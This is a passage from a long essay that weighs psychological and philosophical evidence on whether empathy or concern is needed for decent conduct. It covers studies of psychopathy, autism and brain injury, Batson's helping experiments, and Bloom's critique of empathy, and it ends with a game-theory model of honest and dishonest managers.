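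*Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) combined 14 studies of 5,328 healthy volunteers who filled in questionnaires about their own personality and empathy. Psychopathic traits correlated at −0.35 with affective empathy and −0.23 with cognitive empathy. Psychopathic traits therefore account for about 12% of the variation in affective empathy.

These reviews conflict less than they seem to. Small studies often miss modest differences. If the true gap is 0.40 of a standard deviation and a study compares two groups of 25, as Blair's did, it will get a null result about seven times in ten, so even a long list of null results wouldn't show that there is no gap. Many of the tests that Larsen and colleagues counted also ask people to name the emotion on a face. That is cognitive empathy, which on the usual view is normal in psychopathy anyway.

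But Larsen and colleagues found a higher share of null results in studies with high statistical power (89.29%) than in those with low power (81.45%), the reverse of what we would expect if small studies were missing a real difference. Averaging the reported results may also exaggerate the difference, because researchers are more likely to leave out a null result than a striking one. More than a third of the 66 studies reported their statistics incompletely, and over a fifth of the results were left out altogether.

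The questionnaires raise another doubt, because the link between psychopathy and empathy is much stronger when people describe their own empathy than when they perform a task. A man who agrees on one form that he doesn't care who gets hurt will probably agree on another that other people's pain doesn't bother him, so part of the correlation may come from asking nearly the same question twice. Brain scans haven't settled the matter either. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reports mostly null relationships between the two.

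This evidence supports at most a modest average difference in affective empathy. Larsen (2022), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, had already argued that psychopathy involves weaker emotions, not absent ones. People with the disorder feel less fear than others, for example, but they do feel it. The philosophical argument needs a test case with no empathy at all, and if Larsen is right, few people with psychopathy fit that description.

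### How they judge and reason

In the 1990s Blair tested whether people with psychopathy understand morality. Most people, including young children, think it wrong to hit someone even if the teacher allows it, but think it wrong to talk in class only because there is a rule against it. Blair found that psychopathic offenders had trouble with this distinction between moral and conventional rules, while autistic people could make it. *Autism and Sociopathy*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, presents this as a possible reason why the two groups differ. Oddly, the offenders treated conventional rules like moral ones, saying that these too would hold whatever the authorities allowed, rather than treating violence as a matter of convention. Offenders who hope for release have a reason to sound strict, which may explain these answers.

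Blair proposed that we learn what is wrong through unpleasant emotions. Most children get upset when another child cries, and they come to avoid whatever caused the tears. A child who does not get upset can still memorise the rule, but on this theory will "know the words, but not the music". Larsen objects that unpleasant emotions also lead people to behave badly, as when children join in bullying because they fear being the next victim.

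Later researchers found much less wrong with psychopathic people's moral judgement than Blair's theory predicts. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas, such as whether to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a runaway train from killing five people. Others asked people to rank reasons for and against an act, such as stealing a drug to save one's dying wife. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. It was 0.16 for the dilemmas and a statistically insignificant 0.10 for the ranking of reasons.

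Even these figures may be too high. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Marshall and colleagues also chose to count utilitarian answers to the dilemmas, such as pushing the man, as unusual, though many moral philosophers would call those answers correct.

In a separate analysis of six studies, people with more psychopathic traits treated harm (a correlation of −0.26) and fairness (−0.17) as less relevant to right and wrong. This fits a suggestion, which Marshall and colleagues take seriously, that people with psychopathy know right from wrong but do not much care. Denham doubts that knowing and caring are so separate. She takes from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch the view that someone who is never moved by other people's suffering has not fully grasped why it matters.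 Whichever view is right, someone can give the same answers as everyone else on a test of moral judgement and still treat people badly.

A person can also make sound moral judgements on paper and still be poor at practical reasoning, which is the ability to act sensibly on one's reasons. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that people with psychopathy are poor at it, and that a philosopher who bases morality on reason can therefore explain their conduct as well as one who bases it on feeling. The clinical descriptions support her. Bollard lists impulsiveness, an inability to stick to realistic goals, and a failure to consider consequences that often ends in self-destructive behaviour. A lack of empathy for others doesn't obviously explain why people harm themselves. Persson and Savulescu could reply that caring about one's own future pain takes imagination, just as caring about other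 people's pain does. That may be true, but the fault would then be broader than a lack of empathy, and it would still be false that psychopaths reason as well as anyone else.

### Autism and concern for reasons

Kennett drew much of her evidence from autistic people's accounts of themselves, which Bollard quotes at length. Temple Grandin, a scientist, found other people's complex emotions bewildering. She built what the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as a mental library of videotapes showing how people behave in different circumstances, and replayed them until she could predict what someone would do. Jim Sinclair, a writer, once met a person who was sobbing too hard to answer questions. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that doing something would be better than doing nothing, but not what to do. Eventually Sinclair realised that the person needed someone to touch them.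 Kennett sees in this a wish to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, that does not rely on empathy.

Bollard replies that Kennett has conflated two abilities, working out what others feel and responding to it. Autistic people often find the first hard, but they usually respond once they know what someone feels. Sinclair describes the difficulty as "not understanding rather than not caring". In one experiment by Marian Sigman and colleagues, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. The autistic children were less likely than the others to notice, but those who did notice reacted emotionally and comforted the parent as often as the other children. Isabel Dziobek and colleagues asked adults to say what people in photographs were feeling. The autistic group did worse, but when the researchers told them the right answers, their emotional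 reactions were as strong as those of the non-autistic group.

If so, the two groups do not share a lack of empathy, and Kennett's comparison fails. *Affective empathy as core moral agency* (Aaltola, 2014) also defends affective empathy against the objection from autism. The philosopher Victoria McGeer accepts that many autistic people rely heavily on rules and reasons, but thinks they do so to compensate for difficulty reading others, and that this reliance is not the foundation of their morality.

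Bollard also points out that Sinclair may have acted from duty, as Kennett thinks, from a wish to do what people normally do in such a situation, or from a wish to comfort someone in tears. Sinclair's account doesn't show which motive it was. It also doesn't support Bollard's own claim that the other person's distress affected Sinclair emotionally, because Sinclair mentions recognising the distress but doesn't mention feeling any.

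The reply to Kennett doesn't prove that decency needs shared feeling either. Bollard counts sympathy as a form of affective empathy, so a child who comforts a parent may be sharing the parent's pain, like Tobias, or may be sorry for the parent without sharing it, like Ruth. The experiments show that many autistic people care, but not in which of these two ways. Grandin's mental videotapes are a real example of someone learning by study what other people pick up without trying.

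Both sides of this debate start from a stereotype that many autistic people reject. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) disputes the claim, common among philosophers, that autistic people lack moral empathy. It argues that non-autistic people have a limited ability to empathise with autistic people, and that this may partly explain some terrible treatment of autistic people and diminishes non-autistic people's own moral agency towards them. If each group has difficulty empathising with the other, a test of how well autistic people read non-autistic faces partly measures the difference between the groups, not only a deficit in autistic people.

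Measurement is a problem here too. Simply Psychology's *Relationship Between Psychopathy And Autism* summarises a 2024 review by Maguire and colleagues, who found that some studies report more callous and unemotional traits among autistic people than in the general population. The reviewers warn against taking this at face value. On a questionnaire, a person who shows little on their face, or doesn't know what to say to a crying colleague, may easily look like someone who doesn't care.

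### Conduct after frontal brain damage

Psychopathy and autism both begin early in life, so nobody can compare the same person with and without them. Brain injury allows a before-and-after comparison. The most famous case is Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of his skull. His doctor reported that a capable and well-balanced man had become rude, impatient and unable to keep to a plan. Yet Gage later spent years driving stagecoaches in Chile, which must have required some self-control and some consideration for passengers.

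Better evidence comes from a patient known as EVR, whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio and colleagues studied in the 1980s. Surgeons had removed a tumour and part of his frontal lobes. He remained highly intelligent and could discuss moral problems on paper as well as anyone. But he could no longer hold down a job, he lost his savings in a bad business venture, and two marriages ended in divorce. He was not cruel, and he probably harmed himself most. Damasio proposed that EVR no longer had the emotional reactions that normally steer people away from bad options.

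Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, uses Damasio's work to defend the view that morality rests on reason. If responding to any reason, even a selfish one, involves emotion, then people with weak emotions will respond badly to reasons in general. Their immoral conduct would then be a failure of reason as well as of feeling. This undermines the original argument, which assumed that people could reason normally without normal emotions. It also undermines Kennett's argument, because concern for reasons may itself depend on emotion. The emotion need not be empathy, though, since EVR didn't need to share anyone's feelings to worry about his own savings.

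In *Feeling for others*, Maibom argues from people with frontal damage that someone who can feel neither empathy nor sympathy may still be motivated not to harm others. These patients are the closest to a real counterexample to the claim that empathy supplies the motive for decency. They are a stronger case than Kant's grieving man, because their loss is physical and usually permanent. But most of them grew up with normal emotions and had decades to acquire good habits. They can show that a person may keep refraining from harm after losing empathy, but not whether anyone could have learned to do so without it.

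Patients whose brain damage came early could help show whether children need certain emotions to learn morality. In 1999 Damasio's group described two young adults who had suffered frontal injuries before they were sixteen months old. Unlike EVR, both stole and lied from childhood and showed little remorse, and they reasoned about moral problems at a level more typical of children. This is what we would expect if children do need those emotions, but the sample is only two people. Punishment also had little effect on either of them, so the emotion they needed may have been fear of consequences rather than empathy.

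### What clinical groups can show about necessity

A person who has almost no empathy but reliably treats others well would refute the claim that decency requires empathy. Researchers who study psychopathy are unlikely to meet such a person, because they recruit largely in prisons. The checklist clinicians use to assess psychopathy also gives points for criminal behaviour and irresponsibility as well as for coldness, so a woman who has never felt anything for anyone but keeps her promises and pays her taxes would probably score below the threshold. Studies of people who score above it therefore can't establish how often people without empathy behave badly.

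Even among prisoners, psychopathy scores predict later conduct less well than the disorder's reputation suggests. Larsen and colleagues cite analyses in which the scores correlate at best moderately with outcomes such as reoffending, and reviews in which people with high scores benefit from rehabilitation much as other prisoners do. That benefit would be surprising if a permanent lack of empathy were the main cause of their behaviour, since the programmes don't cure it.

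Most bad conduct also seems to have little to do with a lack of shared feeling. Campos and colleagues looked separately at groups defined by antisocial behaviour rather than psychopathy. These groups were only 0.11 of a standard deviation below comparison groups in affective empathy, but 0.43 below in cognitive empathy. Many people who harm others share feelings about as readily as anyone else, so affective empathy is not enough for decency. The larger gap in cognitive empathy may mean that failing to understand people leads to harming them, but it could also reflect differences in schooling or upbringing.

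Shukla and Upadhyay's volunteers are useful because researchers did not select them for having behaved badly. Their affective empathy and psychopathic traits had a correlation of −0.35. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, nearly two in five of those with below-average affective empathy would also have below-average psychopathic traits. A personality questionnaire is a poor substitute for a record of conduct, but this suggests that people can share others' feelings less than most without being callous, manipulative or reckless.

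A defender of empathy can reply that decency requires only a minimum amount, which nearly everyone in these studies has. The clinical record doesn't rule this out. Correlations show how conduct varies as empathy goes from somewhat low to somewhat high, but whether empathy is necessary depends on how people behave when they have almost none. To test that, researchers would have to find people in ordinary life who report sharing almost none of other people's feelings, check those reports with something better than a questionnaire, and ask the people who live and work with them how they behave.

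They would also have to measure concern separately from shared feeling. Many empathy questionnaires mix the two, so a low score can come from someone who never shares another person's distress or from someone who doesn't care about it. Ruth could score low for the first reason and Viktor for the second. If people with psychopathy mostly lack concern, their conduct is evidence that decency requires caring about other people, but not that it requires feeling their pain.

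## What empathy does to behaviour in experiments

Experimenters can't give a healthy person psychopathy to see how their behaviour changes, but they can make ordinary people feel a little more or less for a stranger and then offer them a chance to help, as Daniel Batson did for decades. Batson uses "empathy" to mean the state Ruth was in when she called the ambulance, so his experiments are about caring for someone and only indirectly about sharing their feelings.

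### Leaving or helping

People who feel for someone and help may want that person to be better off, or they may want to relieve their own distress. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, call a motive altruistic if its ultimate goal is another person's welfare, and egoistic if its ultimate goal is one's own. On this definition, how much someone sacrifices doesn't show whether the motive is altruistic. A comforting hug may be altruistic even though it requires no sacrifice, while a soldier who throws himself on a grenade may be escaping the shame of letting others die. Nor does taking pleasure in helping show that the motive is egoistic, because reaching a goal can please us even when pleasure wasn't the goal.

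We can't observe a goal directly, but we can infer it from what people do when circumstances change. Batson and Shaw imagine that Suzie is suddenly charming to her colleague Frank, who could afford to take her to a concert. She then finds two tickets from her father in her mail, walks past Frank and invites John. While Frank was her only way to the concert, she could have been charming because she liked him or because she wanted to go. Inviting John once she had her own tickets showed that she wanted to go to the concert.

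Batson and colleagues applied this reasoning in 1981. Students watched what they thought was live video of a young woman called Elaine receiving electric shocks, though she was acting. Elaine seemed to find the shocks very hard to bear, and the experimenter asked whether the student would take the rest in her place. Some students could leave after watching two of the ten rounds, while others would have to watch all ten. The experimenters also told half the students that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, expecting this to increase concern for her.

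A student who only wants to stop feeling upset can do that by leaving, which hurts less than electric shocks. Such a student should help less when leaving is easy. A student who wants Elaine to be all right gains nothing by leaving, because the shocks will continue. These are the shares who offered to take Elaine's place:

| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seems unlike the student | 18% | 64% |
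| Elaine seems like the student | 91% | 82% |

Most students left if they could when Elaine seemed unlike them, much as Mara hurried away from the cyclist, but an easy exit made no such difference when Elaine seemed like them. Each group had only 11 students, so 91% means ten people. But In-Mind's *Altruism* counts more than half a dozen experiments with this design, and in all of them people who felt little concern helped less when they could easily leave.

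### Selfish motives that survive an easy exit

A student who feels for Elaine might expect to feel guilty later, or worry about what the experimenter will think, even after leaving the room. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) list the selfish explanations for helping that Batson's group had tested by then, which include escaping distress, disapproval, guilt and shame. To test for fear of disapproval, Jim Fultz, Batson and others varied whether anyone would find out that a participant had refused to help. People who felt concern helped even when nobody would know if they refused. To test whether people help to feel proud of themselves, Batson's group told some participants that the other person's trouble had ended by chance before they could do anything. Participants who felt concern were about as pleased by this as by helping, even though they had done nothing to be proud of.

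Cialdini and colleagues proposed instead that when we take another person's perspective, we may start to see part of ourselves in them, so helping them is partly helping ourselves. If so, there is no clear answer to whether the concern is selfish, because the helper doesn't see the two people as fully separate.

In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson describes an experiment in which participants read about Kayla, who needed help and was a student, a child, a dog or a puppy, depending on the version. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average concern was 4.25 for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. People presumably see themselves more easily in another person than in a dog, so these results count against the idea that concern simply follows resemblance. Someone may still feel at one with a dog, though,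 which these ratings don't test.

Experiments can't refute the view that all motives are selfish, because its defenders can always suggest a subtler reward. But the difference between selfish and unselfish motives matters less for decent conduct than for the philosophy of altruism. A person who helps to avoid feeling guilty will help even when nobody is watching, and will usually do so reliably, whereas a person who helps only to stop feeling upset will leave as soon as there is a way out. The escape experiments do well at separating that unreliable motive from the rest, even if they can't show that anyone's concern is wholly unselfish.

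### How the results stand

Most of Batson's later experiments used written instructions to change how much concern people felt. Some participants read instructions to imagine how the person in need felt, and others to stay objective and detached. Researchers have since repeated these experiments with larger samples. *Does Empathy Promote Helping by Activating Altruistic Motivation or Concern About Social Evaluation?* describes a repeat of one of Fultz's experiments, in which the researchers tested 280 students and published their plan in advance. Students who had imagined the other person's feelings did not volunteer significantly more help than those who had stayed detached. Students who reported more concern did volunteer more, but this is weaker evidence that concern causes helping, because people who are generally kind may both report more concern and offer more help.

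A likely reason for the disappointing result is that instructions to empathise raise concern less than researchers assumed. McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, combined 177 comparisons from 85 papers. Compared with giving no instructions, telling people to imagine someone's feelings raised their concern by only 0.08 of a standard deviation, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Telling them to stay objective lowered it by 0.45. So the "high-empathy" participants in the classic experiments mostly felt what people feel anyway, and most of the difference between the groups came from instructions that lowered the other participants' concern.

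McAuliffe and colleagues also found signs of bias in the comparison Batson used most, between imagining and staying objective. The average gap in concern was 0.68 of a standard deviation, but different methods of correcting for unpublished failures gave estimates from 0.05 to 0.68. Far more studies reached statistical significance than would be expected with such small samples. The reviewers still think a medium-sized effect is likely, because the comparisons with fewer signs of bias show an effect in the same direction.

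If they are right, most people who pay attention to one suffering person feel concern without anyone asking them to. That is good news about human nature, though the evidence comes mainly from Western students who rated their own feelings. It also means that these experiments show fairly well what happens when people suppress their concern, but give little evidence about whether feeling more concern than usual would make anyone behave better.

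### Empathy and everyday conduct

Researchers have also asked whether people with more empathy behave better in ordinary life, and for aggression the link is surprisingly weak. Vachon, Lynam and Johnson (2014), in *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression*, combined 106 results from adults, including students and criminals, and found a correlation of −0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. The correlation was −0.20 for verbal aggression, −0.12 for physical aggression and −0.09 for sexual aggression. If both traits followed a bell curve, the overall correlation would mean that about 53% of people with below-average empathy were more aggressive than average, compared with 47% of people with above-average empathy.

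Ritchie, Neufeld and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting youth aggression with empathy and callous unemotional traits*, found much the same in children and adolescents. Across 192 results, the correlations between empathy and aggression ranged from −0.06 to −0.26, depending on the type of empathy and aggression. Callous and unemotional traits, which include lack of guilt and indifference to other people, predicted aggression better, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.37. Part of that advantage may be artificial, because the scales for these traits and for aggression overlap in content, as with the psychopathy questionnaires. But it also fits the idea that caring about others is what restrains people, and that most empathy questionnaires measure this badly.

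Research on bullying covers children who help as well as children who harm. Imuta, Song and colleagues (2022) combined 128 studies of the roles children play in bullying, with 187,454 participants aged 3 to 18. Bullies, and the followers who assist or cheer them on, had somewhat lower empathy than other children, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.22. Defenders, who step in or comfort the victim, had higher empathy.

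The researchers counted cognitive empathy separately from "theory of mind". Most definitions treat the two as the same thing, but the studies measured empathy mostly with questionnaires and theory of mind with tests that had right and wrong answers. Bullies scored lower on the questionnaires but no lower on the tests. They can evidently understand their victims about as well as other children can, though they may be less inclined to try. Children who defended victims scored higher on every measure, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.32.

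A few studies have separated caring about others' feelings from sharing them. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Anthony Volk, Kristopher Brazil and Andrew Dane describe a survey of 150 adolescents about their empathy and behaviour. Those who cared about what others felt reported more helping and less aggression, whatever their scores on the other kinds of empathy. Understanding others' feelings went with more helping but not with less aggression. Sharing others' feelings predicted neither, once the researchers allowed for the other two. So the teenagers who, like Tobias, caught other people's pain without much concern for them reported behaving no better than anyone else.

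Anderson, Wondrash and Martingano (2025), in *The Relationship between Empathy and Charitable Giving*, report something similar for adults. In two studies with 285 and 192 participants, concern predicted how much people intended to give to charity, while perspective-taking and skill at recognising emotions did not. Concern did not predict giving to political or religious causes. Both pieces of research rely on self-reports, and people who like to think of themselves as caring will probably also say that they help a lot. The results are still suggestive, because this problem should affect every kind of empathy on the questionnaire, yet only concern was a consistent predictor.

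### Bloom's case that empathy misdirects

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that empathy often moves people in the wrong direction. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares it to a spotlight, which lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. When a baby called Jessica fell down a well in Texas in 1987, strangers sent her family large sums of money that had no bearing on her rescue. When an American teenager disappeared on holiday in Aruba in 2005, the American media gave her case far more attention than the mass killing in Darfur at the time. Bloom adds that politicians can use the story of one sympathetic victim to turn people against a whole group. He objects specifically to the sharing of feelings, and would replace it with "rational compassion", which means caring about people while reasoning about how best to help them.

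The best experiment for his case is in Batson (1995), *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, which tested whether concern for one person can lead people to violate justice. Students heard an interview with Sheri Summers, an invented girl with a terminal illness, who was waiting for a drug that would make her life more comfortable. They could move her up the waiting list, ahead of children who had waited longer or were more seriously ill. Of the students asked to imagine how she felt, 73% moved her up, compared with a minority of the others.

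This is good evidence that a warm feeling can make people unfair, but it is awkward for Bloom, because the feeling was compassion, which he recommends. To check that the instructions had worked, the experimenters asked students how sympathetic, warm, compassionate and tender they felt. Bloom can answer that *rational* compassion would have considered the other children. That is probably true, but then it's the reasoning that prevents the unfairness, and reasoning could also correct the bias of someone who shares Sheri's pain, as Persson and Savulescu maintain. The design also made it hard to be fair. The students had listened to Sheri and knew the other children only as names further up a list, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done after hearing from two of the children.

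Compassion can also conflict with honesty. Lupoli and Oveis (2017) asked people to give feedback on a badly written essay. The experimenters made some of them feel compassion for the writer, and those people told more lies to spare the writer's feelings. Whether that counts as kindness depends on what the writer needed. Someone about to submit the essay for a job would have been better off with more honest feedback.

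Bloom's claim about identified victims has fared much worse. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reported that people give more to one identifiable victim than to victims they know only as statistics. Teaching people about this inconsistency led them to give less to the identifiable victim and no more to the others. For years this was a standard example of what is wrong with empathy, but it was an odd one for Bloom to rely on, since more reasoning made people less generous overall.

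The effect may not exist. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the research, which failed with an effect size of .000. The psychologist Gilad Feldman, in a signed review of another paper, describes an earlier meta-analysis of 41 results that found a weak correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and giving more. A later team reanalysed those studies, corrected for publication bias, and got 0.002. According to a 2026 news report, UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, the effect also failed to appear in field experiments and in a study that a journal had accepted before anyone saw the results. These findings remove the main evidence that a named victim attracts money that would otherwise have gone to the many. They don't show that people respond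 to large numbers as they should, because people who give the same to one named child as to a million starving people are still ignoring the difference in numbers.

The preference for insiders is more robust. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) used a sample of 1,403 Americans to repeat older studies, and found that donors favoured their own group by 0.52 of a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. McAuliffe and colleagues cite experiments in which people felt more concern for members of their own group, and were more likely to feel pleasure than concern at a rival group's misfortunes. These findings fit Bloom's view that people feel less for outsiders, though a donor might also favour compatriots out of a sense of duty to them, without feeling strongly for anyone.

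Feelings may also distort people's beliefs about what works. In the experiments in *How Emotional Appeals and Deliberative Thinking Relate to Perceived Effectiveness*, participants saw advertisements for endangered species, some more appealing than others. The more they empathised with an animal, the more effective they thought a donation to it would be, and asking them to think carefully did not remove the link. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to feel first and calculate afterwards, because their feelings may already have biased the estimates they use.

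### People who give to strangers

If Bloom is right, people who help strangers most impartially should have less empathy than others, or at least their empathy should not make their giving more effective. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, compared two such groups with 176 members of the public. One group was 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find out where donations do the most good. The other was 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger.

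On average, the effective altruists gave away 15.6% of their income, the organ donors 10.5% and the public 3.7%. As Bloom would expect, the effective altruists did better than the public on several reasoning tests and worse at recognising emotions in written statements. The organ donors differed from the public mostly in their feelings, with more concern for others and fewer psychopathic traits. Yet when participants divided money between effective and ineffective charities over 16 rounds, both groups chose the effective ones more often than the public did.

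Among both effective altruists and organ donors, people with higher empathy scores gave more to the effective charities, even after accounting for how well they reasoned. In all three groups, people with higher scores also tended to have more impartial attitudes about whom to help. Law and colleagues conclude that the arguments against empathy may be misguided.

This is the best recent evidence against the view that feeling for others makes people partial, but it is not really evidence for affective empathy. The empathy score combined concern for others, awareness of one's own emotions, and low scores on two psychopathy scales. It did not measure whether people share others' pain, so Bloom can accept nearly all of the result as support for compassion. The researchers also excluded empathy for outsiders, the kind most relevant to the argument, because it fitted poorly with the other scales.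 People who have joined a movement for impartial giving or given a kidney to a stranger may also have become impartial for reasons unrelated to their scores.

Still, the organ donors were warmer than the public, and they were more generous than even the effective altruists in a game where they could keep a small sum or give a larger one to people who were more or less close to them. That would be hard to explain if warm feelings generally narrowed people's sympathies.

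### Training compassion

If concern is more useful than shared distress, it should be possible to teach one without the other. To try this, Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues first trained volunteers to share the suffering of people in distressing videos, and the volunteers felt worse. The same people then practised compassion by deliberately wishing others well. When they watched similar videos of equally severe suffering, their negative feelings fell back and they felt more warmth. The first training changed activity in brain regions associated with pain, and the second changed activity in regions associated with reward and affiliation.

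Two other experiments looked at conduct rather than feeling. McAuliffe and colleagues cite both as evidence that compassion training increases helping compared with other kinds of training. In one, Susanne Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer found that a short course in compassion made people more helpful to strangers in a computer game than a course in memory techniques did. In the other, Helen Weng and colleagues had people practise either compassion or controlling their own negative emotions for half an hour a day for two weeks. Afterwards, participants watched one player treat another unfairly in an online game and could spend their own money to put it right. The compassion group spent nearly twice as much as the other group.

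These experiments were small, and people who have spent two weeks practising compassion can guess what the researchers hope to see. The results don't contradict the finding that instructions to imagine someone's feelings have almost no effect, since two weeks of practice is a far bigger intervention than reading a paragraph. Easier methods seem to have little effect. *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction*, a meta-analysis of reading experiments, found an improvement of 0.27 standard deviations in understanding other people, and only 0.19 in shared feeling and helpfulness.

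The distinction matters in practice for carers, because feeling every patient's pain gives a nurse a reason to avoid the ward, while a nurse who wishes the patients well has a reason to go in. On this evidence, Ruth would probably last longer in the job than Tobias.

### Understanding people without caring about them

Cognitive empathy helps an agent get what it wants from other people, whether or not it wants anything good for them. Negotiation is convenient for studying this because each side is openly trying to do well for itself. In experiments that Adam Galinsky and colleagues published in 2008, one participant played the owner of a petrol station and another played a buyer. The buyer could not afford the lowest price the owner would accept, so they could not agree on price alone. But the owner wanted the money for a long sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer would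 need staff, so a lower price plus a promise of work would suit them both.

Participants told to think about what the other side was thinking found such a deal more often than those given no such advice. Telling people to focus on the other side's feelings helped less. In a second kind of negotiation, over several issues at once, perspective-takers created more value for both sides combined and also took more for themselves. Empathy sometimes cost the negotiator money, presumably because people who feel for their opponents give way to them.

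So a selfish negotiator with good cognitive empathy can leave the other side better off too, but this depends on needing their agreement. The owner could refuse to sell, so the buyer had to find out what the owner wanted and offer it. A bully doesn't need the victim's agreement and can use knowledge of the victim's fears to frighten them. That may be why scores on tests of theory of mind had no overall relation to bullying.

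The same skill at understanding others makes people who do care more effective at helping. The children who defended victims were better than average at understanding others as well as more concerned about them. A child who wants to help needs to know whether the victim wants company, help from a teacher or to be left alone. The skill matters less for help at a distance, such as buying malaria nets, which doesn't require reading anyone's emotions. Effective altruists were poor at recognising emotions but still gave away four times as large a share of their income as the public did.

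## How caring about others can pay: visible commitment and partner choice

Caring about others leads people to make sacrifices, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who always cooperate earn less than a lone defector among them. If traits spread when their owners do well, this sort of kindness ought to die out. In the 1980s the economist Robert Frank suggested that it might survive because other people can often tell who has a conscience, and they offer those people opportunities that they wouldn't offer anyone else.

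### Emotions that bind their owners

Suppose you own a shop and want to open a second one in a distant town. You can't watch the manager, who could steal from the till without anyone being able to prove it. Viktor, who took the cyclist's bag, would do it, but Ruth, who stayed with the cyclist, would feel too guilty to steal. If you can tell them apart, you hire Ruth, so the feeling that stops her from taking your money also gets her a good job. Viktor may promise not to steal, but you both know that stealing will be his best option once he has the keys.

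Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, models situations in which people need to bind themselves to actions they will later find unattractive. His idea is that an emotion can bind people when a contract can't because no court could find out who broke it. He gives the example of blushing, which embarrasses a liar, although being known as someone who blushes is a great advantage wherever people have to trust one another.

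Frank extended the idea in a later book, which Collins (2012) summarises in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*. Guilt keeps people honest when cool calculation favours cheating, and anger makes them punish a cheat when calculation favours letting the matter go. If a customer walks off with a £50 coat and suing him would cost £200, a calculating owner does nothing, and a thief who knows this can take the coat without fear of being sued. An owner known for his temper may never need to sue, because thieves expect that he would. Sympathy also fits the theory, because people tend to respond to compassion with compassion, as an essay in Prospect explains.

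The essay also recalls that Frank opened the book with a massacre in an American family feud, in which the Hatfields killed several McCoys and brought more revenge on themselves. A temper can ruin someone on one occasion and still benefit them on average, because it deters people on many others. So the theory doesn't predict kindness in particular. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) lists models in which vengefulness or a taste for aggressive bargaining survives for similar reasons.

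Guilt like Ruth's may have spread because it gets people hired, but it doesn't follow that Ruth is honest in order to get hired, since the reason a trait became common need not be the goal of the person who has it. If her concern were only instrumental, a way to protect her reputation, she would steal whenever she was sure of getting away with it. You would then have no more reason to hire her than to hire Viktor, because guilt makes her worth hiring only if it keeps her honest when nobody is watching.

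*Emotions as strategic signals*, a critique of Frank's game theory, argues that he must be relying on "constrained maximization", a much-criticised idea of the philosopher David Gauthier. Gauthier thought that a rational person would choose to become disposed to cooperate with others of the same disposition, and would then cooperate even when cheating would benefit them more. The obvious objection is that a person whose aims haven't changed will cheat when it benefits them. This is a serious problem for the claim that a selfish person could simply decide to be trustworthy. It is less of a problem for Ruth, who never made such a decision. She would feel so bad about cheating that honesty is her best option.

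### A trust game

To find out whether guilt leaves a person better off, we need to compare Ruth's outcome with Viktor's. The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a method for this in 1992, called the indirect evolutionary approach. In this approach, people's preferences, including their feelings, determine how they play. Only material payoffs, such as money or offspring, determine which preferences become more common, either through inheritance or because people copy those who do well.

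Here are material payoffs for the shop:

| What happens | Owner | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| The owner hires nobody | 1 | 1 |
| The owner hires an honest manager | 2 | 2 |
| The owner hires a thief | 0 | 3 |

Viktor steals because stealing gets him 3 points and honesty gets him 2. Ruth would feel worse about stealing than about losing one point, so she stays honest. If a share h of managers are honest, an owner who hires one at random expects 2h points, compared with 1 for hiring nobody. Hiring at random therefore makes sense when more than half of managers are honest.

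Suppose first that 70% of managers are honest and owners can't tell which ones. Owners hire anyone, and honest managers get 2 while thieves get 3, so thieves become more common. Once thieves make up half of all managers, owners stop hiring and everyone gets 1, so guilt doesn't help the managers who have it at either stage.

Now suppose that something about each manager, such as a tendency to blush, marks them as honest or dishonest, and that this signal is right with probability q. Owners hire only managers who look honest. An honest manager gets a job with probability q, and so expects

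2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q.

A thief gets a job only when the signal is wrong, and so expects

3(1 − q) + 1q = 3 − 2q.

Honest managers do better when 1 + q is more than 3 − 2q, which means when q is above two thirds. The signal therefore has to be clearly better than a coin toss, but it can still be wrong almost a third of the time.

Thieves survive even when the signal is better than that, because owners ignore it once enough managers are honest. Say 90 of 100 managers are honest (h = 0.9) and the signal is right 80% of the time (q = 0.8). Then 18 honest managers and 8 thieves look dishonest. Most of the people who look dishonest are honest, so an owner does better to hire them too. In general, this happens when h(1 − q) > (1 − h)q, or h > q. Likewise, when h < 1 − q, most of the people who look honest are thieves, and owners hire nobody.

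With a signal that is right 80% of the time, the payoffs are:

| Share of managers who are honest | Whom owners hire | Honest managers get | Thieves get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Nobody | 1 | 1 |
| 20% to 80% | Those who look honest | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Above 80% | Everyone | 2 | 3 |

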